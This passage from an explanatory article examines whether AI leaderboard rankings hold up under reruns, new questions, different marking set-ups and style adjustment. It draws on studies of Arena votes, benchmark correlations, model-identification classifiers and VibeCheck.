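Although the totals were similar, an average of 21.2% of the questions changed outcome between one run and another, moving between a win, a loss and a tie. Most of the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 questions changed, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 against it. Close comparisons were the most likely to change. When the two answers were exactly level in a separate run, 43% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when that run showed a clear preference.

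A one-point change was still enough to alter a model's rank on a full leaderboard. When Yorke compared the three runs with Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Its rank moved this much because several models scored within about two points of it.

Yorke also instructed the judge to put accuracy first. This moved the total by only half a point, but 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the standard instructions, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns alone would explain. In an earlier experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge moved the total by 0.18 points and changed 38.3% of outcomes. Two judges can therefore give a model almost the same total while disagreeing about many individual answers.

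Human votes can make the top of a leaderboard just as unstable. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley–Terry model to check the result. In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. GPT-4-1106-preview, in second place, had lost one vote each to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those two losses, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. Removing three votes could change which models were in the top five.

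Removing 92 of the 3,355 human votes on MT-Bench (2.74%) replaced GPT-4 with Claude v1 at the top. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert voters and carefully designed questions make MT-Bench more robust. They may be right, but the comparison also involves only six models, and the leader's margin matters a great deal. The Arena result is a worst case, because the method selects the votes whose removal would do the most to change the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Rankings outside AI can have the same weakness, as removing 17 of 109,892 basketball results changed the top team in an NBA ranking.

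First place can be fragile even when the overall order is stable, because a rank correlation covers every pair of models, while the contest for first may involve only two. In a list of 20 models, swapping the first and second changes one pair out of 190. Kendall's correlation between the old and new lists is 0.99, and Spearman's is 0.998. Even GPT-4.1 mini's jump from 11th to 7th of 28 would leave a Spearman correlation of 0.995 if the other models kept their order. Most pairs on a long list are far enough apart to keep their order when a few votes change, but the top models, which attract the attention, are often too close for that.

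A leaderboard's order can also be stable when the predicted odds are wrong. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that votes between related models were more one-sided than their scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes that picked a winner, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for such relationships improved the predictions but barely changed the leaderboard's order.

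Different sizes of one model tend to use more similar wording than unrelated models do. If voters had rewarded only this shared style, they would have had little reason to prefer the larger Llama so often. But related models can still differ in length and polish, so the preference suggests that voters rewarded ability but doesn't prove it.

### Predicting the leaderboard from the question

If voters favoured the same models to the same degree on every question, knowing the question would not help predict a vote. Frick and colleagues tested this on human votes with Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a system they built to rank models separately for each question.

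To build the system, the researchers take an ordinary language model and replace its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a number for each of 130 AI models. These numbers serve as the models' Bradley–Terry strengths for the given question.

The researchers trained the system on up to 1.5 million recorded votes, using the question, the names of the two models and the vote, but not the models' answers. If the system gave each model the same strength for every question, it would reproduce the ordinary leaderboard.

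On 41,507 votes not used in training, the best version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard improved on the ordinary leaderboard's predictions by several times as much as the ordinary leaderboard improved on assigning equal chances to every outcome. Its predictions also varied sensibly by subject. It rated OpenAI's o1-mini well above GPT-4o for arithmetic and well below it for writing a suspenseful horror story.

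Frick and colleagues then used the predictions to send each new question to the model with the highest predicted strength. In January 2025 they entered four sizes of this "router" on Arena, each as if it were a single model. Together, the four took part in 8,616 comparisons. All four beat Gemini-exp-1206, the best of the 34 models they could choose from. The top router scored 1,389 to Gemini's 1,364. When each was scored on its weakest category, the router led the best single model by 51 points. The routers often sent mathematics to o1 and creative writing to Gemini.

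These gains are evidence against the idea that rankings reflect only a fixed house style, which the evaluator likes equally on every question. Part of the interaction between model and question, i(m, q) in the earlier notation, must be real and predictable. But style could still be involved, because a router could also gain by choosing the model whose style best suits each request.

The largest router was not trained on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objective answers, but it scored 59.3 there and beat every individual model it could choose from. The human votes must therefore have contained some information about which models were better at which tasks. On Arena, choosing a model for each question helped only modestly. The router's 25-point lead over Gemini-exp-1206, the overall favourite, means the router would win about 54 of 100 votes between the two, so using Gemini-exp-1206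 for every question was nearly as good.

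## Do rankings survive new questions when answers are marked against a key?

Tests marked against an answer key can serve as a control for preference leaderboards, because they show how stable a ranking can be when house style has almost no effect on scores. If a ranking on such a test holds when the questions change, that is mostly because of the models' abilities.

### Image recognition

The cleanest evidence comes from image classifiers and predates chatbots. An image classifier outputs only a label, such as "miniature schnauzer", so it cannot have a house style. For almost a decade, researchers compared classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Many suspected that the later models had merely adapted to those images.

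In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and kept 10,000 images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%, but the models' ranking barely changed. AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the deep-learning boom, ranked 64th on both sets. The model that had ranked first came third and the one that had ranked fourth came first, but they were only 0.4 points apart on the old images and both scored 72.2% on the new ones.

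A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The later models' lead grew slightly on the new images, with each extra point of accuracy on the old set corresponding to slightly more than a point on the new one. If the lead had come from adaptation to the old set, it should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues suspected that scores fell because the new images were harder. They built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, using images that more of the crowd workers had matched to the label. Average accuracy on the easiest set was 2 points above the original, whereas on the first new set it had been 12 points below. This choice of photographs changed the scores by about as much as all the progress between AlexNet's successors, yet for each set a straight line still fit the relationship between old and new scores well.

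Recht and colleagues offered a small model of how scores can fall so far without changing the order. Each classifier j has a skill s_j, each image has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct label is Φ(s_j − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

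Two classifiers with skills of 1 and 2 score 76% and 92% on a test set with μ = 0 and σ² = 1. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 64% and 86%. Both get worse, the weaker one by more, and no choice of μ or σ can reverse their order. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that one number describes each classifier completely, so no classifier can be unusually good at birds or bad at night scenes. In the earlier notation, the model omits the interaction i(m, q).

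A rebuilt ImageNet still closely resembles the original, so *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) introduced a dataset meant to be drastically different. It matched ImageNet only in its scale and number of classes, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Salaudeen and Hardt trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The designs, six of them by Freiesleben and Zezulka's count, finished in the same order as on ImageNet, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. Because every network was retrained on the new data, the experiment shows that better learning methods remain better on other data, but not that a trained model would keep its rank on images unlike any it had learned from.

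Marking against a key does not guarantee a stable order, though. Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which produced 160 models that used years of survey data to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades. All of them predicted poorly. When researchers resampled the evaluation data, the winning model for school grades changed more than half the time. The models' scores were so close that chance could easily change the winner.

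### New and reworded questions for language models

Multiple-choice tests can be marked without judging a model's prose. MMLU, one of the best known, covers 57 subjects from law to computer science. *YourBench* (2025) describes software that writes new tests from documents, and reports an attempt to recreate seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each. The new questions were harder, but the Spearman correlation between the models' average scores on the old and new questions was 1.0. The paper bases this figure on seven points, although it names eight models.

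For the 56 combinations of subject and model, the correlation was only 0.30. This figure depends on the difficulty of the subjects as well as the order of the models, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the models changed order. If the new astronomy questions were much harder than the old ones and the new anatomy questions were easier, every model's astronomy score would fall relative to its anatomy score. That would lower the correlation even if the models kept the same order in both subjects. The low correlation does mean that a model's score in a single subject is a poor guide to its score on the replacement questions, so the perfect agreement depends on averaging over all seven subjects.

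In a larger experiment, Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had models write questions about passages for which human-written questions already existed. The passages came from twelve datasets, and thirteen models were ranked on both sets of questions. An LLM judge marked the open-ended answers, but it had the correct answer to compare them with. The Spearman correlations between the rankings depended on who wrote the questions:

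| Writer of the new questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Several models, questions pooled | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Bad questions explain some of the low figures. GPT-4.1 mini put so much detail into its multiple-choice questions that almost every model scored near 100%, which leaves little to rank them by. Small models wrote more questions with wrong answers in the key, and Llama 3.2 3B is very small. The method also worked for a harder test, MMLU-Pro, when a better model wrote the questions from richer material. These questions, based on open textbooks, ranked the models much as six MMLU-Pro subjects do, with a correlation of 0.83, even though nobody had matched the topics. The researchers checked 120 of them by hand and found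 111 completely accurate.

The drop from 0.91 to 0.61 for open-ended questions is harder to explain. Open-ended marking can produce stable rankings, since rankings based on two unrelated academic papers, one about prosthetic hands and the other about testing language models, correlated at 0.97 when the questions were open-ended. But the format changed which models did well. Google's Gemma 3 models ranked in the middle on multiple choice, but the two larger ones beat every other model on open-ended questions about the same papers. They may be better at recalling an answer without seeing options, or the LLM judge may have been more likely to accept answers written in their style. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, so the multiple-choice results are the better control.

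Rewording questions affects rankings less than replacing them. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six tests five times each, leaving the answer options unchanged. Most of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 scored lower, five stayed about the same and one improved. For 15% to 30% of questions, the average model's answer was not the same across the original and its five paraphrases. Yet for every test, Kendall's correlation between the original ranking and the ranking on paraphrases was above 0.9.

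Hua and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.31, for four open models under conventional marking, but their rewordings also changed the instructions and the option labels, whereas Lunardi and colleagues changed only the question. The choice of models also matters. In the paraphrase study, average accuracy ranged from 87% down to 24%, which is close to guessing. Several of the weakest models had identical scores on nearly every test, as they would if they always chose the same option. Such models stay at the bottom whatever the wording, which raises the correlation.

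Scores may have fallen for more than one reason. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had seen some of the older questions in training, in which case a paraphrase removes an unfair advantage. Some paraphrases may also have been slightly unclear, since people had not yet checked them. Either problem could lower most models' scores without changing their ranking much.

### Agreement between different tests

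Finding out whether the better models are better at nearly everything requires different kinds of tests, not just new questions about the same subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted 17 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

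These medians can be read roughly as shares of variance. About 68% of the variance in scores on a typical test would then come from something that helps on all the tests, another 11% from something particular to the category, such as skill at coding, and the remaining 21% from the individual test or chance. On this reading, changing the subject makes a ranking somewhat less stable, but general ability has a much larger effect in keeping it stable.

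Epoch AI warns against taking the exact figures too seriously. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Release dates are a bigger problem, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. METR's Time Horizons includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), so its ranking will be similar to that of any other benchmark with a similar range. Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from the others. The median of 0.73 would probably be lower if every comparison used models from the same few months, which are the comparisons people care about when choosing a model.

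A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that best captures the differences between models, then the next best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model that scored high on it tended to do well on tests of science, programming and mathematics alike. Many models lacked scores on some tests, and the analysis filled each gap using the scores of similar models, which may have made the tests look more alike than they are.

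The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at operating a computer over many steps but poorly at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author immediately recognised this pattern as Claude, Anthropic's model, so the component was named "Claudiness". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, including GPT-5. These models are now well out of date, so the pattern is weak evidence about Claude's mathematics today.

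Claudiness is a pattern shared by one company's models on tests with answer keys, where they do well or badly on the same kinds of question. The cause may be what the company trained them to do rather than how they write. A similar pattern on a preference leaderboard would therefore not prove house style.

Epoch AI also asks where the large first component comes from. In what it calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world the ranking might not hold on a task that no developer had prepared for. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding had not made its models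 exceptional at advanced mathematics.

### When the order changes

Models can rank differently even on closely related tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, differed considerably. The two rankings became much more alike after every model had practised each task through reinforcement learning, without a separate set of training examples. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it agreed both before and after this practice. Part of the original difference therefore came from the models' unequal familiarity with each type of test, which can make two tests of the same ability appear to measure different things.

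Models that answer from documents can also rank differently on synthetic questions than on human-written ones. In these systems, a search tool called the retriever finds relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared the two kinds of question on four collections of documents. When only the retriever's settings changed, the two kinds mostly gave similar rankings, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.84 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording. When five language models were compared using the same retriever, the rankings differed substantially and some were partly reversed.

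This objection is weaker than it first appears because style could affect the marks. Several of the measures compared the answer's wording with a reference answer. For a question about how many state parks Virginia has, the reference gives two sentences of the park system's history before the number, 38. A model that replied "38" would be right but would share almost no words with it. The references averaged 4 words in one human-written set and 204 in another, so a model's usual length could suit one set of questions and not another. GPT-4o had also written the synthetic questions and was one of the five models in the ranking. van Elburg and colleagues list differences in the questions and a bias towards GPT-4o's style as possible causes. If style was responsible, it made the ranking less stable, because house style keeps a ranking stable only when the evaluator's preferences stay the same.

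The most serious counter-evidence comes from a study that used no new questions. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (August 2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 ways. Twenty-four of these set-ups combined one of six orders for the options with one of four formats, such as labelling the options with letters or digits, and a program read the model's written choice. The other two counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer. All 26 set-ups resemble ones in common use.

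The model rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.42 with the ranking from one ordinary set-up, so about 29% of the pairs of models changed order. Gemma 4 31B came first in 16 set-ups and Qwen3 14B in eight, both with solid leads. Two other models also came first, but by only one and three questions. Changing the labels from letters to digits was enough to move first place from Gemma to Qwen, whatever the order of the options. Gemma's accuracy ranged from 31% to 89% across the set-ups.

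Parupudi also argues that neighbouring models are tied on the questions they answer consistently, and that 95.7% of the average gap between them comes from questions whose marks change with the set-up. But those questions make up over 90% of the test, so they would account for most of any gap even if it were spread evenly. A question counted as consistent only if each model got it right in all 26 set-ups or wrong in all 26, and only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions met that standard, depending on the pair.

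The changes of rank are real, but they may not reflect differences in what the models know. The study did not separate wrong answers from answers that the program could not read. A model that knows the answer but ignores the requested label loses the mark, possibly on hundreds of questions. Hua and colleagues found that written answers were steadier than their marks, which makes this explanation plausible. Marking against a key removes the reward for a charming style, but a model can still lose marks because of how it tends to reply, so even these tests do not control perfectly for style.

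### What ability alone would predict

Ability alone can produce rank correlations of roughly 0.8 to 1 between the old and new rankings when the models range widely in ability, the format stays the same and the new questions are well made. If the new test is of a different kind, it is more reasonable to expect 0.7. The correlation could be much lower among models of nearly equal ability, and changing how answers are marked can eliminate it.

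Preference leaderboards are often about this stable, including the three that GPT-4 Turbo judged. The control shows that ability is enough to explain why such a ranking survives new questions, without house style. But it doesn't show that ability is the cause in any particular case. In Recht and colleagues' formula, s_j could also stand for how much evaluators like model j's way of writing, and the order would be just as stable.

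Answer-key tests are more informative when they cover the same models and fields as a preference leaderboard. Suppose a group of models' rankings on coding and law tests correlated at 0.7, after allowing for chance errors, while voters' rankings for the two fields correlated at 0.95. The tested abilities could not fully explain why the voters' rankings were so similar across fields. The rest of the similarity could come from house style, or from a skill the tests leave out, such as explaining things clearly.

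## Does each model keep a recognisable style from one question to the next?

House style can keep a ranking stable only if it persists from one question to the next. If every model wrote chattily on some questions and drily on others, with no pattern, a preference for chatty answers would not favour any model in the long run.

Researchers test whether models have lasting habits by training a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify which model wrote an answer. If the classifier is also accurate on answers that were not in its training data, something about each model's writing must carry over from one answer to the next.

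### Telling models apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written an answer: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. All five were given the same questions. The classifier was an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, with a final layer added that had one output per chatbot. They trained it on 10,000 answers from each chatbot and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It named the right chatbot for 97.1% of the test answers, where guessing would score 20%.

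Those test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the researchers also tried new collections, this time with four small open models. A classifier trained on answers to mostly synthetic questions identified the right model 96.3% of the time on other questions from the same collection. On two collections of questions that real users had asked chatbots, its accuracy was 92.4% and 89.9%, compared with 25% for guessing.

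Much of the evidence is in which ordinary words the models use. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of each answer, a classifier trained on the resulting text still identified which of the five chatbots wrote an answer with 88.9% accuracy. A much simpler classifier, based only on how often words and two-word phrases appeared, reached 85.5%. Its weights show which phrases distinguished each chatbot: "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the others.

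Layout also helps identify a model, but it isn't essential. Accuracy was 73.1% when filler replaced all the text, leaving only headings, bold type, lists and code blocks. Asking the four small models for plain text lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and asking them for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered it to 93.0%.

Today's strongest models can often tell which laboratory's model wrote a text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked other models who had written each one, without offering a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right laboratory for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight laboratories,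 the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was right only 35% of the time.

The models also had to explain their answers, and they described each laboratory's writing in similar terms. They associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and stock phrases. Some habits appeared in more than one kind of writing, such as GPT's aphorisms in both stories and opinion pieces. Others appeared in only one kind, such as the one-line paragraphs in GPT's stories.

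Different models can also have similar styles. Three of the models that Desai and colleagues tested attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, which would explain the resemblance. Sun and colleagues showed that such training can make models harder to tell apart. They could distinguish two untuned models 96.5% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time after training both on the same ChatGPT conversations. Guessing would score 50%. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a model taking over another model's conversation drifts towards the earlier model's style.

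### What survives rewriting

A classifier might be relying on a few verbal tics or on something deeper, such as which points a model makes. Researchers can test this by having another model rewrite the answers and checking whether a classifier can still identify their source. Sun and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) applied the same test to passages about financial risk from seven models, with results that at first seem to contradict those of Sun and colleagues.

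| Version of the text | Sun and colleagues: trained on the rewritten text | Armstrong: trained on originals only | Armstrong: rewrites added to the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 98.7% | not reported |
| Translation | 91.8% (into Chinese) | 96.7% (and back again) | 99.8% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 53.1% | 99.8% |
| Style transfer | not tested | 29.0% | 99.3% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | not tested | not tested |

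In the style transfer, Armstrong told the rewriting model to imitate the risk sections of companies' annual reports. Guessing would score 20% in the first column of results and about 14% in the other two.

Differences in training data explain most of the contradiction. Armstrong's word-based classifier learned its cues from the original passages, and paraphrasing removed many of them. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on the paraphrases, so it could use whatever differences remained. When Armstrong added rewritten passages to the training data, a classifier based on short runs of characters scored above 99% on all the rewrites. The same kind of classifier scored 51.0% on paraphrases when trained only on originals, so the improvement came from the added training data, not from the switch from words to characters.

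The figures above 99% may overstate how much of the source model's style survives rewriting. They are higher than the word-based classifier's score on the untouched originals, which is odd if rewriting only removes evidence. Armstrong always used a paraphrasing model from a different family than the source model. If this meant that different sources had different rewriters, the classifier could have learned to recognise the rewriter instead. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using one rewriter for everything, so their 91.4% is the better estimate.

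*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could still tell which model wrote an answer as obvious cues were removed in stages. It used eight models' answers to 799 questions, with each model from a different family. Guessing would score 12.5%. Using measures of layout, grammar, word choice and meaning combined, the classifier scored 81.4% on the full answers. Its score fell to 76.1% when 15 words were cut from each end of the longer answers, to 71.9% when formatting was also removed, and to 67.0% when capitals and punctuation were removed too.

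Accuracy fell far more when layout and punctuation were used alone, from 52.4% to 25.6%, than when word choice was used alone, from 80.1% to 67.8%. When Modarres and colleagues paraphrased the answers in full and then stripped them in the same way, the combined measures were still 55.9% accurate. Accuracy was much lower with only fifty words from these altered answers, at about 22% for extracts from the beginning or middle and about 27% for extracts from the end.

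These experiments suggest that layout is the easiest part of a model's style to remove. Word choice identifies models better, but a thorough paraphrase erases many of those words. The style that remains probably includes which points a model selects, their order and how much detail it gives, since even one-paragraph summaries of the responses were enough to tell five chatbots apart with 58.1% accuracy.

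Probably not all of this remainder is style. A model that is better at contract law will cite different cases, and a classifier could learn to recognise it by those cases. Classification accuracy therefore measures how distinctive a model's answers are in both content and style. The shallow features may still matter most for a leaderboard, because voters see the answers with their original wording and layout.

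### Some questions leave less room for style

Modarres and colleagues also trained their classifier on three collections of questions and tested it on a fourth. Accuracy averaged 75.5% across the four possible test collections, so most of the signal carried over to new questions. Accuracy varied widely by type of task in one collection, which had 40 questions of each of five kinds. The classifier identified the model for 95.3% of answers that gave advice or argued a case, 87.8% of creative pieces and 84.7% of explanations, but only 39.4% of answers that combined supplied notes and 35.9% of those that rewrote a supplied passage.

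When a prompt supplies material to work from, that material determines much of the answer and leaves models fewer choices. House style would therefore have more room to influence votes on requests for advice than on requests to tidy up an email. The earlier notation simplifies by using a single s(m) for every question. Part of the effect of style depends on the question, so it belongs in the interaction term i(m, q).

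### How VibeCheck links style to votes

Classifiers like these can identify a model, but they don't measure whether people care about the differences. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two models at a time. It looks for traits a reader could describe, then tests how well those traits predict both which model wrote a response and which response won the vote.

The system first shows GPT-4o a small sample of questions, each with both models' answers, and asks how the answers differ. GPT-4o must express each difference as a scale with a description at each end, such as "formal" and "friendly". It then merges similar scales into a shorter list.

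Next, two LLM judges place a larger set of answers on each scale. They give a pair +1 if model A's answer is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no clear difference. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and if its verdict depends on the order, the system records a 0. The system discards any scale on which the two judges agree too little. It also discards scales that fail to separate the models, using the average

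separation = (sum of the scores for all pairs) / (number of pairs)

If model A's answer is friendlier in 60 out of 100 pairs, less friendly in 20 and equally friendly in 20, the separation is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. If both models show a trait equally often, its separation is about 0, however much the trait varies between answers.

The system then fits two statistical models to the remaining scores. One predicts which AI model wrote which answer, and the other predicts which answer won the vote. The system tests both on pairs not used in the fitting. It then uses the pairs whose authors it misidentified to look for traits missing from the list, and repeats the process.

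Dunlap and colleagues used VibeCheck to study why Meta's Llama 3 70B had risen to the top of Arena's English leaderboard in 2024, alongside GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both beat it on tests such as MMLU. LMSYS had already analysed the votes in *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024). It reported that Llama won on open-ended writing but lost on mathematics and coding, and that its win rate against the top models fell as questions got harder. Llama's answers were friendlier and more conversational than its rivals', especially in the comparisons it won. Duplicate questions and a few unusually active voters did not explain its success.

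VibeCheck produced a similar description. Llama joked more, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics than GPT-4 and Claude. It also used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often. Responses with these traits also tended to win votes. Using the traits it found, VibeCheck correctly identified which model wrote each response in 80% of pairs and predicted the vote in 61%. Guessing would score 50% on both tasks, since Llama won half of these comparisons. The traits were therefore somewhat useful for predicting votes, but much more useful for identifying the model.

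Dunlap and colleagues found that the models' styles differed less on technical questions. After one round of searching for traits, VibeCheck correctly identified which model wrote which answer in 65.2% of pairs on science, mathematics and coding questions, and in 74.1% on writing and general chat. It also predicted votes less accurately on technical questions (56.0% against 60.6%). But Llama lost 56% of the technical comparisons, so always predicting a loss for Llama would have been just as accurate. On writing and chat, always predicting a win for Llama would have been right 57% of the time. The traits improved on that by less than four points, a difference that chance could produce with only 277 test pairs.

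Technical answers can still be distinctive. VibeCheck told GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B apart 97% of the time on mathematics problems that both had solved correctly, partly because Llama put its working under headings such as "Step 1". A classifier in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) identified, with over 95% accuracy, which of five GPT models had written a piece of code. The separation on Arena's technical questions may be weaker only because answers about code rarely show the friendliness and humour that set Llama apart in conversation.

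The mathematics problems also show why it is hard to measure the influence of style by predicting votes. With two LLM judges in place of voters, GPT-4o won 76% of the comparisons. VibeCheck's traits predicted the winner 72.8% of the time, no better than always choosing GPT-4o. Style could still have had an influence. If Llama overexplains every solution, that habit could account for GPT-4o's overall lead, but not for why Llama wins on one problem and loses on the next. A perfectly constant house style would therefore not help predict which individual votes a model wins, even though it would affect the ranking most reliably.

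### Being recognisable is not the same as being preferred

House style can raise a model's rank only if evaluators respond to it, knowingly or not. Many of the cues that classifiers use are unlikely to influence them. Few voters would notice that Claude wrote "the" less often than GPT-4o, let alone reward it. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies ten models behind code names using only their one-word answers to just under a hundred questions. Such answers have no layout or tone, and a voter who sees a single answer could not detect a pattern across many.

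People can also notice a difference without it affecting their judgement. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated answers from therapists and language models and guessed which were which. Their guesses were well above chance, but their ability to tell the two apart did not predict their ratings. This is only indirect evidence about leaderboards, since telling a person from a machine differs from telling two models apart, and someone may like a warm tone without knowing where it came from.

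VibeCheck avoids part of this problem by looking for traits that people can perceive and checking them against real votes, but its results are still correlations. Dunlap and colleagues point out that an accurate answer may seem more engaging because it is clear and relevant, in which case being engaging would predict the vote without causing it.

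## How far do rankings move when style is adjusted for?

VibeCheck found that friendliness and heavy formatting are associated with winning votes, but it didn't measure how much a leaderboard's order depends on them. The usual way to measure this is style adjustment, which estimates how strongly evaluators favour measurable features, such as length, and recalculates the ranking as if competing answers were equal on those features.

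### Style terms in Arena's formula

Arena's founders set out their version in August 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. To the difference between the two models' Bradley–Terry strengths, ξ, they added four terms for the difference in style between the answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The z's compare the answers' length, headers, bold passages and lists. Length is a count of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. For each feature, z starts as a relative difference,

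(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

and the calculation then rescales it so that its standard deviation across all the votes is 1. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33 before rescaling, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02, even though both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

Each γ measures how much voters favour a feature. The fit estimates the γ's and ξ's together. The adjusted leaderboard then ranks models by ξ alone, which is equivalent to setting every z to zero.

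The fit can separate γ from ξ only because a model's answers vary. If Claude usually writes less than GPT-4o but sometimes writes more, the votes show whether Claude wins more often when its answer is longer than usual. The adjustment then applies that effect to the usual difference in length between the two models. This assumes that voters respond to a model's usual style in the same way as they respond to its departures from that style.

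In 2024, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out, the other three rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056, probably because longer answers also tend to contain more formatting. These are some of the changes in rank, where several models could share a place:

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
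|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model stayed first, but two small, cheap models fell below most of the large ones. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the style features being adjusted for. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. These win rates are not adjusted for which model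 wrote the answer or how long it was. In the full regression, no tone had a coefficient larger than 0.05 in either direction, the coefficient for emoji was close to zero, and the coefficient for length was still 0.2381. Even so, adjusting for all these features lowered Grok-3 and raised the more subdued Claude 3.7.

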